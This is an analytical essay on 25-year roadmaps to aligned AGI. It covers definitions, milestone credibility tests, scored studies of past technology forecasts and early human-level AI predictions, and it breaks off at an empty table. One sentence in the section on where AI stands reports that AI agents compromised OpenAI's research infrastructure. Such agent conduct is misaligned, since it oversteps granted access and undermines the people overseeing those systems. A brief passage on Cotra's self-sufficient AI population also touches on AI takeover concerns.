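# Roadmaps to aligned AGI within 25 years: which milestones are credible and how past technology timelines have fared

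## What a 25-year roadmap claims and how to judge it

In a technology roadmap, a company, government or research group names a distant goal, lists the results that have to come before it, and puts dates on them. One such goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work at least as well as people do. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, describes how, within a decade, AGI went from far-fetched speculation to a concrete target for many of the largest AI organisations.

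A 25-year roadmap to aligned AGI claims that AGI will exist within that period and that it will reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. If the period starts in December 2026, it ends in December 2051. Some roadmaps also predict fusion power and reformed institutions.

People promise these things together because each would supply something another needs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that intelligence and energy have long been the fundamental limits on human progress and that both will become wildly abundant in the 2030s. He added that with both (and good governance), people could in theory have anything else. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE's latest fusion energy road map aims to bridge known gaps* (2025) describes a US government programme in which AI speeds up fusion research and fusion plants then power the next generation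 of AI.

But AGI, fusion and institutional reform are different kinds of problem. AGI is mostly a software problem, though chips matter a great deal, and developers can copy a program almost for free and try a new version within months. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power behind AI grows about tenfold a year, because a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation, spending grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit of computation (the product is 11.25, which they round down). Fusion is heavy engineering. Testing whether a material survives inside a reactor requires a machine that reproduces the conditions there, which can take years to build. Institutional reform requires people to agree, which no experiment can settle, and those who stand to lose can refuse.

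A roadmap that depends on all three is at most as likely to succeed as the least likely of them. If their probabilities were 80%, 50% and 20%, the chance of all three happening would be at most 20%, and 8% if they were independent.

### The terms

Researchers do not agree on a definition of AGI. OpenAI's, which Ajeya Cotra quotes in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score systems on ten equally weighted abilities drawn from the psychology of intelligence testing, including reasoning, working memory and long-term memory storage. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with zero for long-term memory storage. *Measuring Progress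 Toward AGI* (2026) uses the full range of human cognitive abilities as its reference point, and starts from the problem that it is unclear how far today's systems are from matching it.

The forecast date for AGI depends on how AGI is defined. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, distinguishes "minimal AGI", an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from "full AGI", which can also manage exceptional feats such as developing new scientific theories. He gave minimal AGI even odds by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* (2025). Changing the definition therefore moves the same person's forecast from 2028 to between 2031 and 2034.

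Forecasts vary far more across the whole field. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites one survey of AI researchers with central estimates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Forrester, a consultancy that defines AGI more loosely, dates its arrival to 2026 in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

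Alignment also has a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, an aligned system reliably does what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is testing or watching it. Altman uses a broader sense. He wants a robust guarantee that AI systems act towards what people collectively want over the long term. That goal is much harder, because people would first have to work out what they collectively want, and engineering can't do that for them. It is therefore fairer to judge a technical roadmap by the narrow sense.

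Superintelligence is AI much better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task. Genewein and colleagues reserve the term for systems more capable than large organisations of humans.

Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, takes the idea back to I. J. Good. Good argued in 1965 that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better one still. A common model of this loop is a single equation:

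dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the AI's capability, k is a constant, and r measures how strongly capability feeds back into its own growth. When r is 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. Growth is slower when r is below 1, and when r is above 1, capability reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally, since some limit would probably stop the process first.

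His own contribution concerns the generation time, or how long one trip around the loop takes. Suppose the first new system takes six months to build and each later one takes half as long as its predecessor. Six months plus three plus one and a half, and so on, adds up to twelve, so an endless series of generations would fit into one year. If every generation instead takes six months, only two fit into a year, and the curve cannot reach infinity at a finite date however large each improvement is, though growth could still be very fast. This loop is a large part of why estimates of the time between AGI and superintelligence range from months to decades.

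### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI is now very strong at long technical tasks but still falls short of AGI by the stricter definitions. AI systems have settled famous open problems in mathematics and, according to Genewein and colleagues, converted a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps, were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the company's research organisation. Yet people still set the research priorities, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that progress at Anthropic is about twice as fast as its historical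 rate, mostly because of AI, though METR considers anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. Alignment is less advanced. In July OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and in September it acknowledged that it does not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement. Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts fear alignment would fall behind if recursive self-improvement took off.

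### Forecasts, targets and plans

A date in a roadmap can be a forecast, a target or a step in a plan. The statisticians Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos warn in *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a section of their textbook, that businesses often confuse these. AI companies and governments do too, which matters because evidence against one kind of date may not be evidence against another.

A forecast is an estimate of what will probably happen. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They mean an AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. We can judge the forecast by waiting to see whether such a system appears, but only if their assumption of no substantial deliberate slowdown holds. If governments halted the largest training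 runs next spring and 2027 passed without such a system, that would not show the forecast was wrong.

A target is what an organisation aims to achieve by a date. OpenAI, for example, aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. To concentrate effort, a company may set a target it has only a one-in-three chance of hitting, and a miss would then show little about its judgement. Outsiders can fairly ask whether the company met its target, who measured the result, and how often it met earlier targets. They should not assume that OpenAI thinks it is more likely than not to succeed by March 2028 unless the company says so.

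A plan proposes what should happen and in what order, but it doesn't predict that it will happen. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Releases Finalized Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026) sets out an aim of commercial fusion power in the mid-2030s. The department commits no specific funding, however, and makes its milestones contingent on money from Congress and on future partnerships with industry. If Congress provides nothing and no plant is running in 2036, the engineering sequence could still have been sound, and the missed date would not count as a failed forecast.

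A plan should still be judged separately on whether its steps would lead to the goal and whether anyone will take them. A plan that is certain to work if adopted, but has a one-in-twenty chance of adoption, raises the chance of reaching its goal by at most five percentage points.

### Medians and calibration

Forecasters usually summarize their view as a median, the date by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the crowd's estimate for *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 15 April 2030 as of early December 2026. Such a date leaves a 50% chance that the event happens later, possibly much later, so it isn't a prediction that the event will happen in 2030.

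For judging a 25-year roadmap, the probability of AGI by the final year is more useful than the median forecast. Imagine two forecasters who both have a median of 2035 for AGI. Anna gives it a 90% chance of arriving by the end of 2051, because she thinks the remaining problems are ordinary engineering. Ben gives it 60%, because he suspects that if current methods have not worked by 2035, they never will. A table of medians would not show that they disagree sharply about whether the roadmap will succeed.

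Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If Anna makes twenty predictions at 70% each and is well calibrated, about fourteen should come true, and anything from twelve to sixteen would be unremarkable. If only eight do, she is almost certainly overconfident, because a well-calibrated forecaster with independent predictions would do that badly only about once in 200 tries. A single prediction can't be checked this way, because 70% could have been the right probability whether or not the event happened.

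That is a problem for AGI forecasts, because AGI will arrive for the first time only once. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field. Evidence on calibration therefore has to come from forecasts about older technologies and from smaller AI predictions whose dates have passed.

### Five tests of a milestone

A milestone is a dated intermediate result that has to come before the goal. Since the goal may be decades off, milestones are the only part of a roadmap that anyone can check early. A credible one passes five tests:

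1. An outsider can tell whether it has happened.
2. Someone wrote down the definition in advance.
3. Someone other than the builder judges the result.
4. Missing it would change the estimate for the final goal.
5. It comes with a probability or a range of dates.

This is a working standard, not an established one, though Sarma and colleagues argue for much of the same. They want concrete triggers tied to things people can observe, and forecasting institutions independent of the organisations whose futures they predict.

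Writing down a definition of AGI early stops a builder from declaring success on whatever the system turned out to do well. Barnett (2020) opened the Metaculus question more than six years ago. *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces its conditions on another forecasting site. They include a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges converse by text, image and audio and try hard to tell the machine from a person. One can argue about whether passing this test amounts to AGI, but the test is hard to fudge.

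Independent judges matter even when a company grades its own model sincerely, because standard AI tests become unreliable over time and can give the wrong answer. According to Sarma and colleagues, systems often reach the ceiling of a leading test within two years of its release, and test questions have leaked into training data across widely used suites.

Roadmap writers probably neglect the fourth test most. Sarma and colleagues suggest two events that would force people with long timelines to reconsider: AI completing multiweek software projects on its own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If neither had happened by 2035, people with short timelines would have to explain why. If a company could miss a milestone without anyone moving the final date by a month, that milestone is publicity. A date without a probability, such as "by 2035", could mean a 30% chance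 or a 95% one, so nobody can score it afterwards.

The tests can conflict. Cotra thinks the term AGI is too vague to be worth arguing over and proposes a different milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. This means AI systems together with the chips, power stations and robots they would need to keep copying themselves if every human suddenly died. She thinks such a population might exist within five years and more likely than not will within ten. The milestone bears directly on her main concern, whether AI could take over the world. But nobody can run the experiment, and she expects a period when people will be unsure whether the milestone has been reached. A two-hour test conversation is easier to check but gives much weaker evidence about what happens next.

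## Long-range technology forecasts that have been scored

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they called "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century. It is one of the few long lists of technology forecasts old enough to score, and its 33-year horizon is fairly close to the 25 years of an AGI roadmap.

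Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, scored the list of forecasts from *The Year 2000* with a panel of eight experts. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, each expert independently rated the forecasts from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A 3 meant that the innovation had not arrived but still might. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

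The panel gave its best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, pervasive business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to home receivers, and the many uses of lasers. It rated human hibernation worst. Kahn and Wiener had listed hibernation twice, once for hours or days and once for months or years, and both entries were among the bottom four. The other two were nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and cheap ground-based defence against ballistic missiles.

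Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a far better score. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each innovation a great likelihood, and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of these estimates. They may have meant that they expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to happen, or only that each of 90 to 95 had a good chance, say 65% or more.

Muehlhauser prefers the stronger reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If all 100 innovations on the first list were more likely than everything on the second, Kahn and Wiener must have given each one a probability above 83%, but about 45 happened. Untrained people do much better on general-knowledge questions, where they are right 70 to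 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. Kahn and Wiener were overconfident even on the weaker reading.

They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser thinks this disclaimer referred to their broad political and economic scenarios. The disclaimer would be hard to apply to a list with "very likely" in the title.

Albright sorted the innovations into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with less than about half in every other field. He attributes the difference to steady trends that already existed in computing in 1967. Capability was rising and cost was falling, and forecasters could extend both trends, whereas they had no such trend to extend for human hibernation. Cheaper components also let more people experiment with computing, and their improvements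 kept the cost falling.

This is plausible, but Albright arrived at it after seeing the results, and the computing forecasts may simply have been easier. Companies were already buying computers in 1967, so predicting pervasive business use was less risky than predicting hibernation.

The score also depends on who scores the forecasts. Rantanen (2007), who wanted to improve on such lists by adding known patterns in how technologies evolve, counted only about 20 of the same 100 innovations as having happened by 2000.

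### Accuracy by method and horizon

Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger study from the engineering firm Bryce Space and Technology. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018) covers 769 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, drawn from 16 documents that include United Nations population projections, *The Limits to Growth*, two NASA studies and *The Year 2000*. Of these forecasts, 761 were specific enough to assess, and the team managed to check 435. It lacked the time or evidence to check the rest.

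Mullins counted a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a 1975 forecast that an event would happen in 2000 has a horizon of 25 years, so it succeeds if the event happened within seven and a half years of the predicted date, between mid-1992 and mid-2007. If the forecaster gave a range of dates, Mullins used that range instead.

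By this rule 152 of the 435 forecasts succeeded, or 35%. *The Year 2000* did about average, with 12 successes out of 32. The methods with more than a handful of forecasts compare as follows:

| Method | Verified forecasts | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 38 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 15 | 41% |
| Models | 109 | 41 | 38% |
| Gaming and scenarios | 133 | 40 | 30% |
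| Expert sourcing | 61 | 10 | 16% |

Almost all the expert forecasts came from one document, a 1964 study by Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer for RAND. The 16% therefore mostly reflects one exercise from more than sixty years ago. It is a poor basis for judging expert surveys in general, or for ignoring experts and just extending measured trends.

Some of Gordon and Helmer's forecasts were also very hard to interpret. They predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a lightweight, rocket-type personal weapon, but the bazooka dates from 1942, so the scorers assumed they were misreading the forecast.

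The success rate of quantitative trend analysis also varies widely between documents. NASA's *Outlook for Space* got 19 of 28 forecasts right with this method, while the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Agriculture: Toward 2000* got 2 of 10. This gap is larger than the one between trend analysis and expert opinion, so the subject and the forecaster may matter more than the method.

Mullins also compared the methods with random guessing, which would succeed 21% of the time if events could fall anywhere within a 59-year span. With outliers removed, quantitative trends clearly beat guessing, at 49%, but expert sourcing scored only 17%. Mullins's conclusion that every method beats guessing is therefore too strong. Expert sourcing passed only because Mullins tested whether a method was significantly worse than guessing, and 58 forecasts were too few to show that.

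More surprisingly, longer-range forecasts do not appear to have been less accurate. Forecasts more than 20 years out succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 33% for forecasts of 11 to 20 years and 34% for ten-year forecasts. These differences are well within what chance could produce.

That is partly an effect of the scoring rule, because the allowed window grows with the horizon. A ten-year forecast has a six-year window, and a thirty-year forecast has an eighteen-year window. The success rate can therefore be the same at both horizons even if errors grow in proportion to the horizon. For someone who needs to know whether a technology will exist by a particular year, an error of eight years is worse than an error of three, whatever percentage of the horizon each represents.

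An earlier study by an overlapping team, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), found that accuracy did fall as the time horizon grew. The study covered only technology forecasts and tested nine attributes of each. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Under the same 30% rule, forecasts up to ten years out succeeded 38 to 39% of the time and longer ones 14%.

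The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Mullins included no forecasts shorter than ten years, so the study could not have detected a fall at around ten years. Fye and colleagues removed forecasts beyond 20 years as outliers, so their 14% is not evidence about a 25-year horizon.

But the two studies still disagree about forecasts of roughly 11 to 20 years. The later study found that 33% came true, and the earlier one 14%. The later study's wider range of subjects does not explain the gap, because its technology forecasts alone succeeded 37% of the time. The choice of documents is a likelier reason, since Open Philanthropy selected its documents partly for analytical rigour, and success rates varied enormously between them. Between about a seventh and a third of such forecasts seem to come true roughly on time, depending on who made them.

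### Early, late or never

Both teams found that events came early about as often as late, contrary to the common view that technology always arrives later than promised. Simply adding a few years to the date therefore does not improve a long-range forecast.

However, the finding covers only events that happened. Mullins could calculate an error in years for 236 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis. The other 187 have no date of occurrence, in most cases presumably because the event had not happened when the team checked. Any that happen in the 2030s will count as very late. These undated forecasts make up more than two-thirds of the 271 failures, and the rest are events that came too early or too late.

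The average timing error in Gordon and Helmer's exercise is misleading because most of what the experts predicted had not happened at all. Nineteen of the expert forecasts have a date, and those events happened about six years earlier than predicted, on average. Taken alone, that figure would suggest that the experts were too cautious. In Fye and colleagues' data, expert forecasts had the largest number of events that eventually happened, while quantitative methods predicted timing best. A panel of specialists may therefore be more useful for judging whether AGI is feasible than for predicting whether it will come in 2035 or 2050.

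### Military technology for 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports the most favourable result of the large studies. It examines 81 statements about warfare in about 2020, taken from works of 1991 to 2000. The sources range from a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon to an adventure novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists rated the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), with at least four scientists rating each one. The average rating was 0.76.

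This is about twice the success rate in Mullins's study, but the scoring was more lenient. A technology counted as available if anyone in any developed country had tested a finished system, offered one for sale or put one into experimental use, even if no army had adopted it. Half-right forecasts earned half a point. Kott and Perconti also removed caveats, so that "possible by 2020, if research goes well" became "available by 2020". This change raised a forecast's score if the technology arrived and lowered it otherwise.

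They chose this standard because they wanted to test forecasts of technology alone, and whether an army buys a weapon depends on politics and on whether a war breaks out. The same distinction matters for AGI. A laboratory could demonstrate a system years before most companies used it, so a forecast of the demonstration should be more accurate than a forecast of the economic effects.

As in Albright's results, forecasts about information technology scored higher than those about hardware. The 38 statements about sensing, command and control, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87. The 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65, and those about weapons that fire at visible targets scored lowest, at 0.50. The sources contradicted each other in that category. Some expected an aircraft laser that could destroy another aircraft, while O'Hanlon expected no laser weapons on ground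 or air platforms.

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. Three separate collections of forecasts, from different decades and with different judges, therefore show the same pattern, though none controlled for difficulty. This is probably the most useful regularity in the literature for a roadmap that puts AI and fusion on one timetable, because it suggests that dates for computing deserve more confidence than dates for heavy engineering. The pattern does not necessarily extend to machine intelligence, because early forecasts of human-level AI were also about computers and they failed.

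Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they checked whether the predicted technologies appeared, but not how many important technologies appeared that nobody had predicted. A forecaster could score 0.76 and still miss the invention that decided the next war. The other studies don't count unpredicted technologies either.

### Why hit rates are hard to interpret

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser concludes that it is difficult to learn much of value from past forecasting exercises, including the study he had commissioned.

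Vague wording is the most basic obstacle to scoring forecasts. A 1980 forecast that world population would be 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check. A 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is harder to score, because a program that does well only on IQ tests might count, and so might a chess computer. Another 1964 forecast was for a central data storage facility with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which it came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

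Scoring even a precisely worded forecast can take some guesswork. A forecaster predicted in 1980 that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000, but the scorers' sources had figures only for other years.

A more serious problem is that forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and without them we can learn almost nothing about calibration from a hit rate. We can at least infer a rough probability from Kahn and Wiener's remarks about bets, but most of the others left nothing from which to infer one.

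These forecasts also usually lack a baseline, and without one, anyone can get a high score by predicting things that are nearly certain. The ideal baseline would be a poll of educated people from the same year, or a simple extension of the existing trend, but hardly anyone collected such comparisons at the time. Mullins's study and Fye and colleagues used a random guesser instead, which Muehlhauser does not find convincing.

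Kott and Perconti cite one small exception, a 1981 set of 18 scenarios for mental health care, in which researchers predicted that nine would happen within 30 years and nine would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions were right. Coin tosses would get nine right on average, and 13 or more about one time in twenty. So the forecasters probably had some skill, but 18 predictions on one subject are limited evidence.

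Muehlhauser adds that few of the forecasters had much reason to care about accuracy. He found no sign that the people behind even the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check their forecasts. One also cannot tell from the old records what made some forecasts better, because nobody assigned methods to forecasters at random. People who now know about base rates and have practised calibration may do better than the forecasters of 1964, but the size of any improvement cannot be estimated from the old scores.

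These objections apply strongly to any single percentage, but somewhat less to comparisons within one study, where the same judges applied the same rule to every forecast. That is a reason to trust the gap between information technology and hardware more than the 45%, the 35% or the 0.76, though differences in difficulty could still explain part of the gap.

### Did the futurists do acceptably or badly?

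In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, published in June 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, answered a common objection to forecasts about AI, that people have always been bad at predicting the distant future. He thought the record was better than that. He wanted forecasters who were not famous for having been right, so he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions from the non-fiction of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein.

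Arb found hundreds of predictions about events 30 or more years ahead. Asimov was right 44% of the time, Clarke 47% and Heinlein 32%, excluding ambiguous cases and near misses. On the predictions that the scorers considered difficult, Asimov and Clarke did better (48% and 58%), while Heinlein got one out of 17 right.

In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. In 1949 Clarke predicted that there would be robot explorers all over Mars by 1983.

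Karnofsky concludes that novelists' casual guesses were mediocre but not hopeless, and that forecasts based on thousands of hours of work should deserve at least as much attention. He accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but thinks they could still make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. On that view, Kahn and Wiener's 45% is respectable and their mistake was to claim 90%.

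By September the programmer Dan Luu had published a long rebuttal. According to Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu*, Luu argues that futurists' record is quite bad overall, and that this counts against current attempts to predict the long-run future. Luu took the futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Luu gave the other five no comparable score because their predictions were too vague, too few or mostly too far in the future to judge.

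Luu and Arb got different results partly because they scored different people and partly because they used different scoring rules. Luu reads each prediction strictly as written and counts a near miss as a miss. Adding all of Arb's ambiguous cases and near misses back in as failures lowers Asimov's score to 35%, Clarke's to 40% and Heinlein's to 28%, still far above the scores of Luu's futurists. The remaining gap probably reflects how bold the predictions were and how generously Arb read them.

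Kurzweil's case shows that a forecaster's score can depend heavily on how the predictions are marked. He has claimed to be right 86% of the time. Karnofsky cites two outside assessments of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. For 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. For 2019, the false ones outnumbered the true by almost three to one. These predictions were much less accurate at twenty years than at ten, which fits the findings of Fye and colleagues better than those of Mullins.

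Karnofsky wants to know whether thinking about the distant future is worth the effort, and a 40% hit rate on surprising predictions is plenty for that purpose. Luu's strict reading is the fairer standard for a roadmap, because people may spend money on the basis that particular things will happen by the particular dates it gives. Most of the science fiction writers' predictions would not qualify under that standard, since they had no clear date and Arb generally filled in the author's average horizon.

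Luu did find some people who predicted well, including the engineer Steve Yegge, whose accuracy was about 50%, and the leaders of Microsoft in the 1990s. They all had deep knowledge of their own field. But the comparison cannot show that expertise made them accurate, because Luu chose them from memory as people with a good record, and Gordon and Helmer's panel had expertise too.

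## Early predictions of human-level AI and the state programmes that followed

The founders of artificial intelligence also knew their field deeply, and several expected machines to match people within a few decades. They began fairly modestly. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men to work for two months at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They hoped for a significant advance on at least one of a few problems, such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. They gave no date for human-level AI, an older term for roughly what people now call AGI.

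Existing computers might be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, according to the Dartmouth proposal, but the major obstacle was that nobody could write programs that made full use of them. This judgement matters for later forecasts because, if it was right, a few good ideas might be enough, and those could come in any year. As late as 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. According to Muehlhauser (2016), a Samsung Galaxy S6 phone is 2.9 million times faster than that machine.

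### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

In 1957 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, made four predictions for the next ten years in a talk he had written with Allen Newell. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would also discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Computers would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements about them. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints much of the talk.

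The chess prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. That was thirty years late, and the 30% rule in Mullins's study would have allowed a delay of only three years. AI has now indisputably proved important theorems, but it is hard to find one from before 1967, even by lenient standards. Most psychologists still don't write their theories as programs. Whether the music prediction came true depends almost entirely on which critics one asks, since Simon had already heard from "a competent judge" that one computer's compositions were aesthetically interesting.

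Simon never withdrew his predictions. When a philosopher asked him for the reference, he replied that he regarded them as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and would make them again for the same reasons (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). It is unclear what standard he used to judge them successful.

Predictions like these can be wrong about the date, the method or the definition. The chess prediction was mostly wrong about the date. Early programs looked several moves ahead, scored the positions they reached and worked back to the best move. Deep Blue did much the same on vastly faster hardware, so the researchers of 1957 had a workable method but needed more time. If the method is wrong, more time doesn't help unless someone finds a different approach. If the definition is wrong, either nobody can tell whether the predicted event has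 happened, or it happens and means less than people expected.

Chess was also poorly defined as a milestone towards AGI. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, the first AI researchers believed that anyone who grasped the essence of great chess would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. Deep Blue reached the top level of chess but could do nothing else, so its success was very weak evidence of how far away AGI was.

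### The famous predictions and their context

Simon's best-known prediction, first made in 1960, was that machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, by 1980. People usually date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. Simon still claimed that machines would be technically able to do all the work people do, and in 1980 they were far from able to.

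I. J. Good, the statistician behind the idea of an intelligence explosion, is a better case to study because he kept giving dates. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, provided that anyone built one within a century. His range was therefore roughly 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he named 1978. By 1970 his guess for an "ultraintelligent" machine was 1994, give or take ten years. His central date had moved about fifteen years later in eleven years, so the goal was getting further away, though a useful brain and an ultraintelligent machine are not quite the same target.

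Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A better-known prediction comes from a 1970 *Life* magazine article, in which the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as promising a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying this and later called the quotation made up.

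There are good reasons to believe Minsky. Darrach described watching the Stanford robot Shakey hurry from office to office, but Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said the team never demonstrated anything for him because it was changing computers at the time. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky's account of his own views came decades later. He recalled sharing John McCarthy's opinion that AI would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing it is from 1981. It is safest to leave the *Life* quotation out of any tally of predictions.

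### What other researchers expected

Many people in and around the field never shared this optimism. Claude Shannon, who had co-signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. In 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to convince John Pierce of Bell Labs at a panel discussion, where he asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

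The best evidence of what ordinary researchers expected comes from a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to the field (Michie, 1973, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*). About 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The 50 years ended in 2022, so the first two groups, nearly three-fifths of the sample, were wrong, though the most pessimistic group could still be right.

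Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that the poll's median answer was fifty years, longer than in almost all later surveys. But the poll seems to have offered only five options, with none between twenty and fifty years, so anyone who expected a wait of thirty-five years may have chosen fifty.

Donald Michie had a motive to produce encouraging forecasts, because he ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh and a government review was about to recommend moving money away from work like his. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, found in the archives that Michie had given the same questionnaire to ten researchers at a conference on Lake Como. The answers don't fit very well with her view that his forecasting was typical of an AI establishment known for overoptimistic projections.

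The contrast with Simon and Minsky is largely explained by who makes public predictions. People who expect human-level AI in fifteen years usually have more reason to give a talk about it than people who expect it in eighty. AI Impacts (2015), a group that studies AI forecasts, compared public statements with surveys of similar people and found that the survey dates were roughly a decade later. The six earliest public predictions in its collection all put human-level AI less than 30 years away, the collection's median, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

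### Always twenty years away?

A common joke is that human-level AI has been twenty years away since the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this claim on a database of 257 predictions, of which 95 gave a usable date. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint when someone had given a range. The most common answer was 16 to 25 years ahead, which accounted for 34 of the 95 predictions. Armstrong and Sotala found a similar pattern among the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed.

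They tested a second joke, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. It found little support, as only 12 of 55 forecasts predicted AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Their most quoted finding was that experts did no better than non-experts. Of 62 "expert" predictions, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of 33 "non-expert" ones, and the graphs of the two groups' predictions looked almost identical. If years of work on AI made no difference to people's forecasts, there would be little reason to listen to researchers on this subject.

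The finding came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public version of the database had no column for whether a person was an expert. Its "expert authority" column recorded how the person had arrived at the date. That label applied to experts who relied on their own intuition and to laymen who relied on what experts had told them, and exactly 62 predictions carried it. An AI researcher who gave an argument or a model therefore counted as a non-expert.

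Five people, including Good, Moravec and Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Darrach, the *Life* journalist, was classified as an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made the error.

Armstrong then repeated the analysis with people grouped by what they worked on. The table combines his percentages with AI Impacts' median dates for predictions made since 2000. The medians use the date at which each person seemed to think AI became more likely than not.

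| Group | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead | Median date (since 2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
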